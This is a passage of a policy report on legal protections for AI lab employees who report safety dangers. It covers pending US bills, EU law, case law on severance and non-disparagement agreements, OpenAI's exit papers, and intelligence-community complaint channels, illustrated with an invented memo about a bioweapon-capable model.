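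The bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

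It would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep these cases out of court. Arbitration sends a case to a private decision-maker, who usually hears it in private, so other employees may never learn of it. California can't easily solve this problem itself, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, that federal arbitration law overrode a state ban on making workers sign such agreements.

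Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list many gaps. Their most important criticism is that, because of how the bill defines danger, it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. An employer could claim that almost any response was appropriate. Suppose the manager in the memo had delayed the launch by a week and added a filter that testers could easily get around. A tester who reported the danger would have to argue that the filter was inadequate before a court would treat her as a whistleblower.

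Employers can defend the phrase by arguing that reporting a problem shouldn't earn special protection if the company is already fixing it. But an employee often can't see what her managers are doing about the problem, especially in a lab that divides its work into compartments. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, and they note that the law for federal employees works without it.

The bill also leaves out violations of state law, even though most American law on dangerous AI comes from the states. It doesn't cover the staff of outside evaluators, which often have no paid contract with the lab, and it doesn't mention threats to an employee's visa. It awards double back pay but doesn't clearly compensate for lost shares. A hypothetical researcher with a $300,000 salary and $2 million in unvested shares who spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 before interest, which may be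 much less than she lost.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 113 would have banned retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Most of the argument about the draft concerned its three-year limit on state AI laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

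In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and left out the whistleblower section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that section the draft's "best-thought-out provision." The post adds that the new bill sets up a confidential federal channel that employees could use as members of the public, but "they just can't keep their job afterward."

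That claim is too strong for California, where SB 53 already protects covered employees who report to a federal authority. The channel is also narrower than the post suggests. It takes reports of critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control, so a warning about a model that hasn't yet done anything may not qualify.

The FRONTIER Act could weaken SB 53 indirectly. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53's ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its employees, so the ban would probably survive. But if the federal law displaced SB 53's framework rules, an employee could no longer report a breach of those rules as a violation, and would have to prove a catastrophic risk instead.

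Congress had enacted none of these protections by early December 2026. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter supporting it, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the act's sponsors had pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems.

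The defense bill was still moving through Congress in December; the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. Senators file far more amendments to this bill each year than Congress adopts, so the June proposal was not certain to be adopted. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the industry group Chamber of Progress already wants the next Congress to take up AI safety.

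Some safety groups also put other demands ahead of whistleblower protection. In September, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards, independent evaluation and respect for state laws. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed and published, mentions whistleblower protections as deserving attention but leaves them out of its minimum requirements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, also signed this one.

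### What employers and security officials object to

Few companies have publicly criticized whistleblower protection itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, but that position applied to the bill as a whole. Critics of the Great American AI Act mostly objected to its limits on state law.

Employers' best argument is that a court can decide with some confidence whether someone broke a rule, while competent researchers often disagree about whether a model poses a substantial danger. If the law protects every reasonable belief about danger, a company may struggle to dismiss a poor employee who has recently emailed a regulator with such a concern. This is a real problem, but federal agencies have dealt with it since 1989, and all these laws let an employer win by proving that it would have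 fired the person anyway.

Security officials worry more about where the information goes. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government argued before the Supreme Court that protecting a disclosure about airline security would endanger the public. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "those concerns are legitimate," but left them to Congress and the president. The federal employees' law deals with part of the problem by requiring employees to disclose classified information to approved recipients, such as an inspector general, rather than the press.

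Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill makes a similar distinction for hazardous capability information. A "federal authority" could be a biosecurity specialist who has a secure room or a clerk who has an ordinary email account. The officials have the stronger argument, but it is a reason to direct the dangerous details to the right office, not to leave the person who reports them unprotected.

### Europe's route to the public

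The European Union protects more people and, in some circumstances, lets them go public. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, and people working for suppliers. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An engineer in a lab's Dublin office can report to a national authority, or to the European Commission's AI Office, without telling her employer first.

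The directive still mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so failing to address a serious danger can itself be a breach. Employees in the EU therefore avoid much of the gap in protection that American employees face.

Article 15 of the directive protects disclosure to the public in a few situations. A person can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest," such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go public at once if reporting to the authorities would put her at risk of retaliation or would probably achieve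 nothing, for instance because an official is colluding with the company.

The directive overrides non-disclosure agreements and trade secret claims, and employees can't sign these rights away in an arbitration agreement. However, the person must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach. Someone who published instructions for making pathogens would struggle to meet this test, because they could report that a company launched a model that helps make pathogens without including the instructions.

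Enforcement of the EU's whistleblower directive depends on national governments, and some missed the deadline to put it into national law. In March 2025 the EU's top court ordered five countries to pay for the delay, including €34 million from Germany. The directive would probably do little for an American employee in San Francisco, because her employer could fire her in California, where no European court could easily reinstate her.

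### Going to the press in the United States

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors at Boeing, thought the company was mishandling its financial controls. They spoke to a Seattle newspaper, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't protect them, because it lists federal agencies, Congress and supervisors as recipients of protected reports, but not the media.

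In 2003, shortly after the government warned of a possible hijacking plot, federal air marshal Robert MacLean learned that it planned to save money by removing marshals from overnight flights. He told a reporter, and the government dropped the plan after the story ran. It later fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 2015 because the federal employees' law, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't limit who may receive most disclosures, and his was prohibited only by an agency regulation, not by an act of Congress.

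The First Amendment doesn't help a private employee much, because it restrains the government, not her employer. Connecticut, unusually, lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech that the Constitution would protect from the government. SB 53, section 1102.5, New York's law and Grassley's bill all leave journalists off their lists of protected recipients. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure too when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, a standard close to the European rule.

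That addition seems reasonable for facts such as a broken promise or an ignored warning. A lab should be more cautious about extending it to technical material, because a tester who misjudges the danger of a transcript and publishes it can't retrieve it from the internet.

### The memo, recipient by recipient

Suppose one of the testers in California wants to report the invented memo. She reasonably believes that the model's instructions could help someone make a biological weapon and kill more than 50 people. The 50% limit appears in the company's published framework. The table shows how she would probably fare.

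| Recipient | (a) The dangerous instructions | (c) The score exceeds the limit | (d) The manager launched anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague on the risk team who can fix the problem | SB 53 protects her, but she should use the lab's secure system | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| California's Attorney General | SB 53 probably protects her; describing them is safer | Protected by SB 53 and 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 and 1102.5 |
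| A federal safety or law enforcement agency | Same, but only through an official equipped to hold them | Protected by SB 53 and 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 and 1102.5 |
| The SEC | No reason to send them | Also covered by securities law if the company may have misled investors | Same as (c) |
| Her own lawyer | Trade secret immunity may apply, but the lawyer rarely needs them | Immunity applies if she is reporting a suspected violation | Same as (c) |
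| The EU's AI Office | Could breach US export controls | SB 53 doesn't name it | SB 53 doesn't name it |
| A journalist | No protection, and a danger to the public | No protection | No protection, unless she and her colleagues are complaining about their own treatment |

If the limit appeared only in an internal document, parts (c) and (d) might not show any violation of law. She would then lose the protection of section 1102.5 and the trade secret immunity, and her protection would depend on meeting SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold. A tester in New York could still rely on that state's danger standard.

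### Reporting the danger without the recipe

The instructions in part (a) cause nearly all the difficulty in the table, and a first report seldom needs them. An official has to know what could happen, why the tester believes it and how soon someone must act. She could write something like this:

> I test AI models for safety. In tests that ended on March 3, an unreleased model gave instructions for making a biological weapon that I believe an untrained person could follow. That result put the model over the limit in the company's published safety framework. On March 5 a manager decided to release it anyway, and the launch is planned for March 20. The instructions are in restricted file 114, which two reviewers can open. I have not copied the instructions or attached them here. Please ask the company to preserve the file, and tell me how an official with biosecurity training can examine it.

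The letter contains nothing a stranger could use to hurt anyone. It is also detailed enough to count as a report of a specific danger, while a letter that said only "our model is unsafe" might not be. The file number lets an investigator demand the right document from the company, so the tester doesn't have to remove it from the building. She should mark the letter confidential and send it only to the official, to stay within the trade secret immunity.

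If an official does need the instructions, the right office depends on the kind of danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models with the labs' cooperation and has staff who can interpret a transcript. Each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, a sensible contact if an attack seemed possible. Nuclear weapon details belong with the Energy Department because they may be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces them, and an official without the right clearance can't lawfully receive such data.

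The California Attorney General can lawfully receive a report but is poorly suited to storing a pathogen protocol. SB 53 doesn't hold the Attorney General to the written need-to-know rule that binds the Office of Emergency Services, though it does require the Attorney General to consider public safety and national security before passing a report to other officials. Similarly, a member of Congress can press a company for answers, but an ordinary congressional office isn't equipped to store weapon instructions securely.

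A lab can make secure reporting easier by telling its safety staff in advance which officials have agreed to receive hazardous details and how to reach them. An employee who can't find a secure recipient may send them to an insecure one. The lab has at least as much reason as the employee to prevent that, even though some managers will dislike giving staff a regulator's phone number.

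## Setting terms for departing employees

When the head of testing who wrote the invented memo leaves the lab, she will remember much of what she saw there. Before she goes, the lab can ask her to promise to keep protecting its secrets. It can also ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, in which she promises not to criticize the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing secret.

The second promise, not to disparage the company, does very little for security. If a former employee tells a podcast that the company is reckless, she embarrasses it but reveals nothing a thief could use. If she praises its unpublished training method and explains how it works, she gives away a trade secret, yet a non-disparagement agreement forbids only the criticism. Criticism can contain a secret, but the duty to protect secrets already covers that. Once they start talking, proud people can let details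 slip just as angry people can, so a security officer has reason to worry about both.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. His exit papers included a non-disparagement clause. The papers and his messages with the company made clear that if he refused to sign, he would lose his vested equity in 60 days, according to a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #8*. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying long enough. Kokotajlo's was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

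On May 17 the news site Vox described the agreement. It banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Because of that secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the agreement. OpenAI had been pressing people to sign within a week of leaving since at least 2019, according to an Ars Technica article reposted as *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (l33tdawg, 2024).

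Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

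In a May 23 memo, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," whether or not they had signed, and apologized for taking so long to change the wording (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also said it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the clause unless the promise was mutual (Quartz). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of past employees, so some who had negotiated mutual promises may still be bound.

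The clause could have deterred people from speaking even if, as Altman said in the company's defense, OpenAI never took anyone's equity. A researcher deciding whether to speak in 2023 had no way of knowing that the company wouldn't enforce it.

OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring, shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest. By his account, the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Zvi considers this terrible policy too, but points out that Aschenbrenner would at least have received something for his signature. OpenAI had asked Kokotajlo to give up his right to criticize it in exchange for something he already owned.

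Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in employment contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had started removing them in June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that it would not enforce old agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Neither promise covers criticism unrelated to safety, so they may not help someone bound by an old agreement who wants to criticize the company's pay or politics.

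### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the Right to Warn letter, which made four requests of AI companies. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees among them all signed anonymously.

| Request | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested benefits | OpenAI and Anthropic changed their terms. No US law requires this in full. |
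| Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and gives covered employees access to the Attorney General's hotline. It provides no independent expert body. |
| Let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets | SB 53 doesn't protect statements to the public. |
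| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No US law for AI companies does this. The EU's whistleblower directive allows something similar for breaches of the AI Act. |

Grassley's pending bill would not meet the third or fourth request either.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial," but she did not address the four requests. Google declined to comment, which Zvi preferred to OpenAI's response.

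Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed whistleblower protections, but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be "outright dangerous." He argued that AI researchers had long been free to discuss catastrophic risks in public because companies trusted them with secrets. He would have accepted a request that asked only for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

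Achiam overstated what the letter asked for. It accepted that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if an adequate process existed. But it didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and in practice that would often be the employee. His objection is therefore a good one against the fourth request, at least for technical details that could hurt people, but not against the first, because a company can give up non-disparagement agreements entirely without releasing any secrets.

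### Severance agreements and *McLaren Macomb*

In 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently laid off 11 workers who had greeted visitors at its surgery center. It offered them severance pay if they promised never to disclose confidential information or make public statements that could "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital. They also had to promise not to reveal the agreement's terms to anyone except a spouse or professional adviser, unless the law compelled them to. A worker who broke the agreement would owe damages and the hospital's legal fees.

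The NLRB ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees an agreement that broadly waives their section 7 rights. It reasoned that the offer itself discourages employees from using those rights, when they may feel they need the money (NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements Requiring Employees to...*). The ruling overturned two 2020 decisions that had allowed such terms unless the employer also acted coercively.

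In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit upheld the Board's order on a narrower ground. The hospital had laid people off without bargaining with their union and then dealt with them without going through the union, so the offer was illegal even under the 2020 decisions. The court declined to decide whether an agreement's wording can be illegal by itself. The Board's rule therefore remained binding, as the law firm Fredrikson explained, but no longer looked very secure.

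Jennifer Abruzzo, the NLRB's general counsel at the time of the 2023 decision, said that employers could still protect trade secrets for a limited period and ban maliciously false statements. Her successor withdrew that guidance in 2025. *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Venable, objects to the time limit because a trade secret has no fixed lifespan. The objection has merit, particularly for AI, because instructions for making a pathogen don't become safe to publish after two years.

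The Board unanimously applied its *McLaren Macomb* precedent against the phone retailer Prime Communications in April 2026. The company's agreements contained a non-disparagement clause meant to be "as broad as possible" and barred departing employees from contacting their colleagues, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). Two of the three Board members said they would be open to reconsidering the precedent (NLRB). In May an NLRB judge ruled against Detrex Corporation, whose agreement protected "confidential and proprietary information" without defining "confidential." A general sentence preserving section 7 rights did not make the agreement lawful, according to Buchalter's *Detrex Corp* (2026).

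Carey, the current general counsel, has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case against Valley Radiology. She wants a severance agreement to be illegal only if it contains "an explicit waiver of Section 7 rights that is not narrowly tailored," according to Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges*. An ordinary non-disparagement clause doesn't mention Section 7, so it would probably pass her test. The Board has had the votes to adopt that test since August, but *McLaren Macomb* was still in force in early December 2026.

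Even if the decision survives, it offers limited help to people like Kokotajlo. It doesn't cover supervisors, and it protects section 7 rights, which rarely extend to warnings about danger to the public. A lab could draft a clause that banned only criticism of its models' safety and expressly allowed complaints about working conditions. That clause might well be lawful under *McLaren Macomb*, though it would silence the people the Right to Warn letter was about.

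### California Government Code 12964.5

Since January 2022, section 12964.5 of the California Government Code has barred terms in exit agreements that stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that a non-disparagement clause must say, in substance, that nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from discussing harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful." A clause that breaks the rule is unenforceable.

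The California Government Code still lets the employer ask for a general release, in which the employee gives up her legal claims against the company. But the employer must tell her she has a right to consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. She may sign sooner if she does so knowingly and voluntarily.

Like sections 232 and 232.5 of the Labor Code, section 12964.5 can protect someone who speaks up alone, but it covers only disclosures about "unlawful" acts. Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in OpenAI would not have qualified. The head of testing has a better argument, because a launch in breach of her company's published framework violates SB 53. The company might reply that this isn't an unlawful act "in the workplace," and she would rather not have to test that question in court.

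### Confidentiality in a settlement

A settlement ends a particular dispute, such as a researcher's claim that the company fired her because of her sex. The company has better reasons for wanting confidentiality in a settlement than in a form it gives everyone who leaves. It may fear that other employees will expect similar payments, and it doesn't want to pay to end a dispute and then see the same accusations published. The researcher may want privacy too, especially if she is looking for another job.

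Keeping the payment amount confidential is reasonable, and California permits it, according to AALRR's *California's SB 331 New Restrictions on Employee Separation Agreements*. But the clause that the NLRB rejected in *McLaren Macomb* barred employees from disclosing the agreement's terms to co-workers as well as to the public. A lab should at least let employees who aren't supervisors discuss the payment with colleagues, a union and the NLRB.

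The wish to end a dispute peacefully justifies only limited restrictions on what a departing employee can say. Section 12964.5 makes an exception for negotiated settlements of discrimination and harassment claims that the employee has already filed in a legal proceeding or through the company's own complaint process. Crowell & Moring's *California Implements Greater Restrictions on Employee Settlement, Separation and Other Employment Agreements* describes a companion law, passed in 2018 in response to the MeToo movement and later extended, that restricts how far settlements can hide the facts of such cases. Within those limits, people who have fallen out can sensibly agree to stop insulting each other. The same reasoning doesn't justify paying an employee to stay silent about a dangerous model, because the people the model could hurt are not parties to the settlement and get none of the money.

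Companies also worry that former employees will lie about them. Defamation law already lets a company sue over false statements that damage its reputation, and a clause limited to deliberate or reckless falsehoods would cover those that defamation law doesn't.

### A sound exit

A lab can protect its secrets with a fairly short procedure:

1. **Allow time.** Send the papers before the last day and invite the employee to show them to a lawyer. Five business days is California's minimum. Federal law already gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and a lab could give everyone as long.
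2. **Collect devices and files.** Close her accounts, recover laptops and badges, and ask about copies on personal devices. Let her keep her contracts and pay records. Any form certifying that she has returned everything should exclude documents she lawfully gave in confidence to a lawyer or an official. Otherwise she must either lie or reveal that she made a report.
3. **List the continuing secrets by category.** The list can follow the model clause for current staff: weights, unpublished methods and scores, hazardous instructions, and passwords. Each duty should end when the information properly becomes public. Name someone who can answer questions, but don't require her to get permission before she speaks.
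4. **State her reporting rights.** Name the officials she can contact without telling the company, including the SEC, whose rules separately forbid contracts that impede reports to it. Include the notice of trade secret immunity.
5. **Leave her equity alone.** Say in writing that lawful speech can't cost her vested equity or her chance to sell it. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone shut out of the sales.
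6. **Keep the agreement itself open.** Let her show it to anyone. If earlier leavers signed something worse, release them in writing, because a statement that the company doesn't intend to enforce a promise leaves the promise in place.

The lab can still sue the head of testing if she reveals a secret on the list. It loses only the power to punish her for an opinion. Under these terms, she could tell a reporter that she resigned because a manager overruled her and launched a model she thought unsafe, and that four of her team's nine posts were empty. She could not give the reporter the unpublished score of 61% or the instructions the model produced.

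## Building a reporting channel that can carry secrets

An employee who finds something dangerous in a secret file needs to tell someone who is allowed to hear it. American intelligence officers have the same problem, and Congress gave them a procedure for it in 1998.

### From an inspector general to Congress

The main federal whistleblower law excludes employees and contractors of the 18 US intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act gives them a way to bring a complaint to Congress without breaking secrecy rules. Its sponsors used the agencies' own phrase, declaring that Congress has a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

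The complaint must involve an "urgent concern," which usually means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, and so does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. A disagreement about policy doesn't. The procedure is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, and it works like this:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog who works inside the government but has some independence from the agency's managers.
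2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Since 2024, the 14 days start when the employee confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee can go to the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, then get and follow the head's directions on how to do it securely.

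The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. Nobody can challenge the officials' decisions in court.

A lab could copy two smaller provisions almost word for word. The first lets the employee tell a member of either committee that she has filed a complaint, and when, without revealing what it contains. That makes it harder for an agency to lose the complaint without anyone noticing. The second lets her give an inspector general classified information she wasn't cleared to see, if she follows the rules for handling it. An engineer who comes across another team's pathogen transcript needs the same assurance, because otherwise she can't report the danger without admitting to a security violation.

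### Two complaints that stalled

On August 12, 2019, the office of Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, received a complaint alleging that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, and Biden's son. The complainant had heard about the call secondhand. Atkinson saw some signs of political bias in the complainant but found the complaint credible. On August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who oversaw the intelligence agencies.

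Maguire had seven days to forward it. Instead, he consulted the White House Counsel's Office, which told him that executive privilege, the president's power to withhold some communications from Congress, covered much of the complaint. His office also asked the Justice Department whether the law applied. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that it didn't, because an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and the president's diplomacy wasn't one. The department's criminal division reviewed the complaint instead and found no campaign-finance violation.

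The argument had some basis in the statute's wording, but it meant that lawyers who worked for the accused president had decided Congress wasn't entitled to the complaint. Inspectors general from across the government protested that the opinion "could seriously undermine the critical role whistleblowers play" (Euronews, 2019).

The complaint still reached Congress because Atkinson wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee in September. He pointed out that the director had in the past sent Congress even complaints that failed the "urgent concern" test. Maguire forwarded this one 30 days after receiving it, on September 25, once the White House had released its record of the call. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

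The current administration still rejects Atkinson's account. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. But the White House's own record shows Trump asking for an investigation of Biden, so the central allegation didn't depend on the complainant's or Atkinson's motives.

A newer complaint stalled at a different step, getting the security directions needed to take it to Congress. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, alleging that officials had restricted an intelligence report for political reasons and that an agency lawyer had failed to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general found that the first claim didn't appear credible and was unable to assess the second. The complainant chose to go directly to Congress,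 which required security directions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly from June, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026).

Eight senior members of Congress finally got access to the complaint in February 2026. Three weeks later, the complainant still had no directions for meeting the full committees, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). The Republic reported that Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and said the classified details had required an extensive review. Senator Tom Cotton, one of the Republicans who saw the complaint, agreed that it didn't appear credible, so the delay may not have hidden anything important.

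Still, the law sets deadlines for the inspector general and for forwarding a credible complaint, but none for giving security directions. The complaint stalled at the step with no deadline, in the office of the person it accused. A lab that writes "the security team will advise you how to proceed" into its reporting policy risks the same result.

### Directive 19 and punishment by other means

The 1998 act gave people a way to complain but no specific protection from punishment for doing so. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, signed in October 2012, prohibited agencies from retaliating through personnel decisions or by taking away a person's security clearance. An intelligence officer who loses her clearance can't do her job, even if nobody fires her. The equivalent in a lab is removing a researcher from a project's access list, which looks like routine security but can quickly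 leave her unable to do her work.

Under the directive, an employee can ask her agency's inspector general to review a suspected reprisal. If that fails, she can request a review by a panel of three inspectors general, which has 180 days to finish once it convenes. Neither can force the agency to act. The agency's head must "carefully consider" the inspector general's recommendation but doesn't have to follow it.

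Congress wrote the protections into law in 2014 and added the intelligence committees and their members as recipients. It didn't give contractors specific protection from reprisals until 2018. By then Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had given secret documents to journalists and argued that official channels offered someone in his position no protection. He leaked so much that a better channel might not have stopped him, but he was right that contractors lacked specific protection. AI labs also rely on contractors for safety testing, and SB 53's protections don't cover them.

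All this depends on inspectors general being able to annoy their superiors without losing their jobs. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that he had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. A lab's chief executive could fire an internal watchdog with far less publicity.

### Asking permission to publish

Intelligence agencies also require prepublication review. Current and former officers must submit books, articles and speeches about their work for approval, and for many of them the duty lasts for life.

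Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to get the agency's approval before publishing. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled that he had breached a position of trust and must hand over everything he earned from it. The majority thought an officer who decides alone what is safe to publish could harm the agency, partly because foreign sources might stop trusting it to keep secrets. Three justices dissented.

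Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that the agencies' standards were vague, that reviewers took too long, and that the rules gave reviewers too much room to censor critics. One of them, Mark Fallon, had written a book about the abuse of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. The Defense Department took more than seven months to review it and demanded 113 cuts. A federal appeals court ruled against the officials, relying mainly on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The same appeals court had told the CIA in 1972 that a review should take no more than 30 days.

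A lab might like this arrangement. It could ask employees to submit everything they write about AI, for life, and sue anyone who didn't.

An AI lab would have a much weaker case than the CIA for reviewing employees' writing before publication. Government reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, under a public standard that forbids using secrecy to hide embarrassment, and an author can ask a judge to review their decision. A lab's reviewer would apply the company's own standard and answer to people whose shares might lose value. Requiring permission before employees discuss their working conditions would probably violate labor law, and the SEC penalized KBR for requiring its legal department's approval in a narrower setting. A private employer would also find it hard to claim a former employee's book earnings if the book revealed no secrets.

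A narrow prepublication review is reasonable. Labs already review technical papers before their researchers publish them, and a former employee may want a second opinion on whether a paragraph gives away a training method. The review should cover only technical details on the lab's list of secrets. The reviewer should have ten working days to mark the exact words that cause the problem, state the harm they could do, and suggest a replacement. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the author should be free to publish, unless the passage might contain hazardous capability information, such as instructions for making a pathogen. In that case, an outside specialist should decide within another ten days.

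### When colleagues disagree about the engineering

Most safety disputes in a lab don't involve misconduct. Two competent people look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release. A whistleblower form designed for reporting who broke which rule is poorly suited to these disagreements.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, an employee who disagrees with an agency position on a technical matter can file a "differing professional opinion." She explains the position, her reasons for disagreeing, and what could happen if she is right. A panel with relevant expertise reviews it, and she can propose candidates for one seat. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which she can appeal to the agency's top staff official. She can also ask the agency to publish the file.

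Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The NRC rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September. By then the Associated Press had obtained the document and reported on it.

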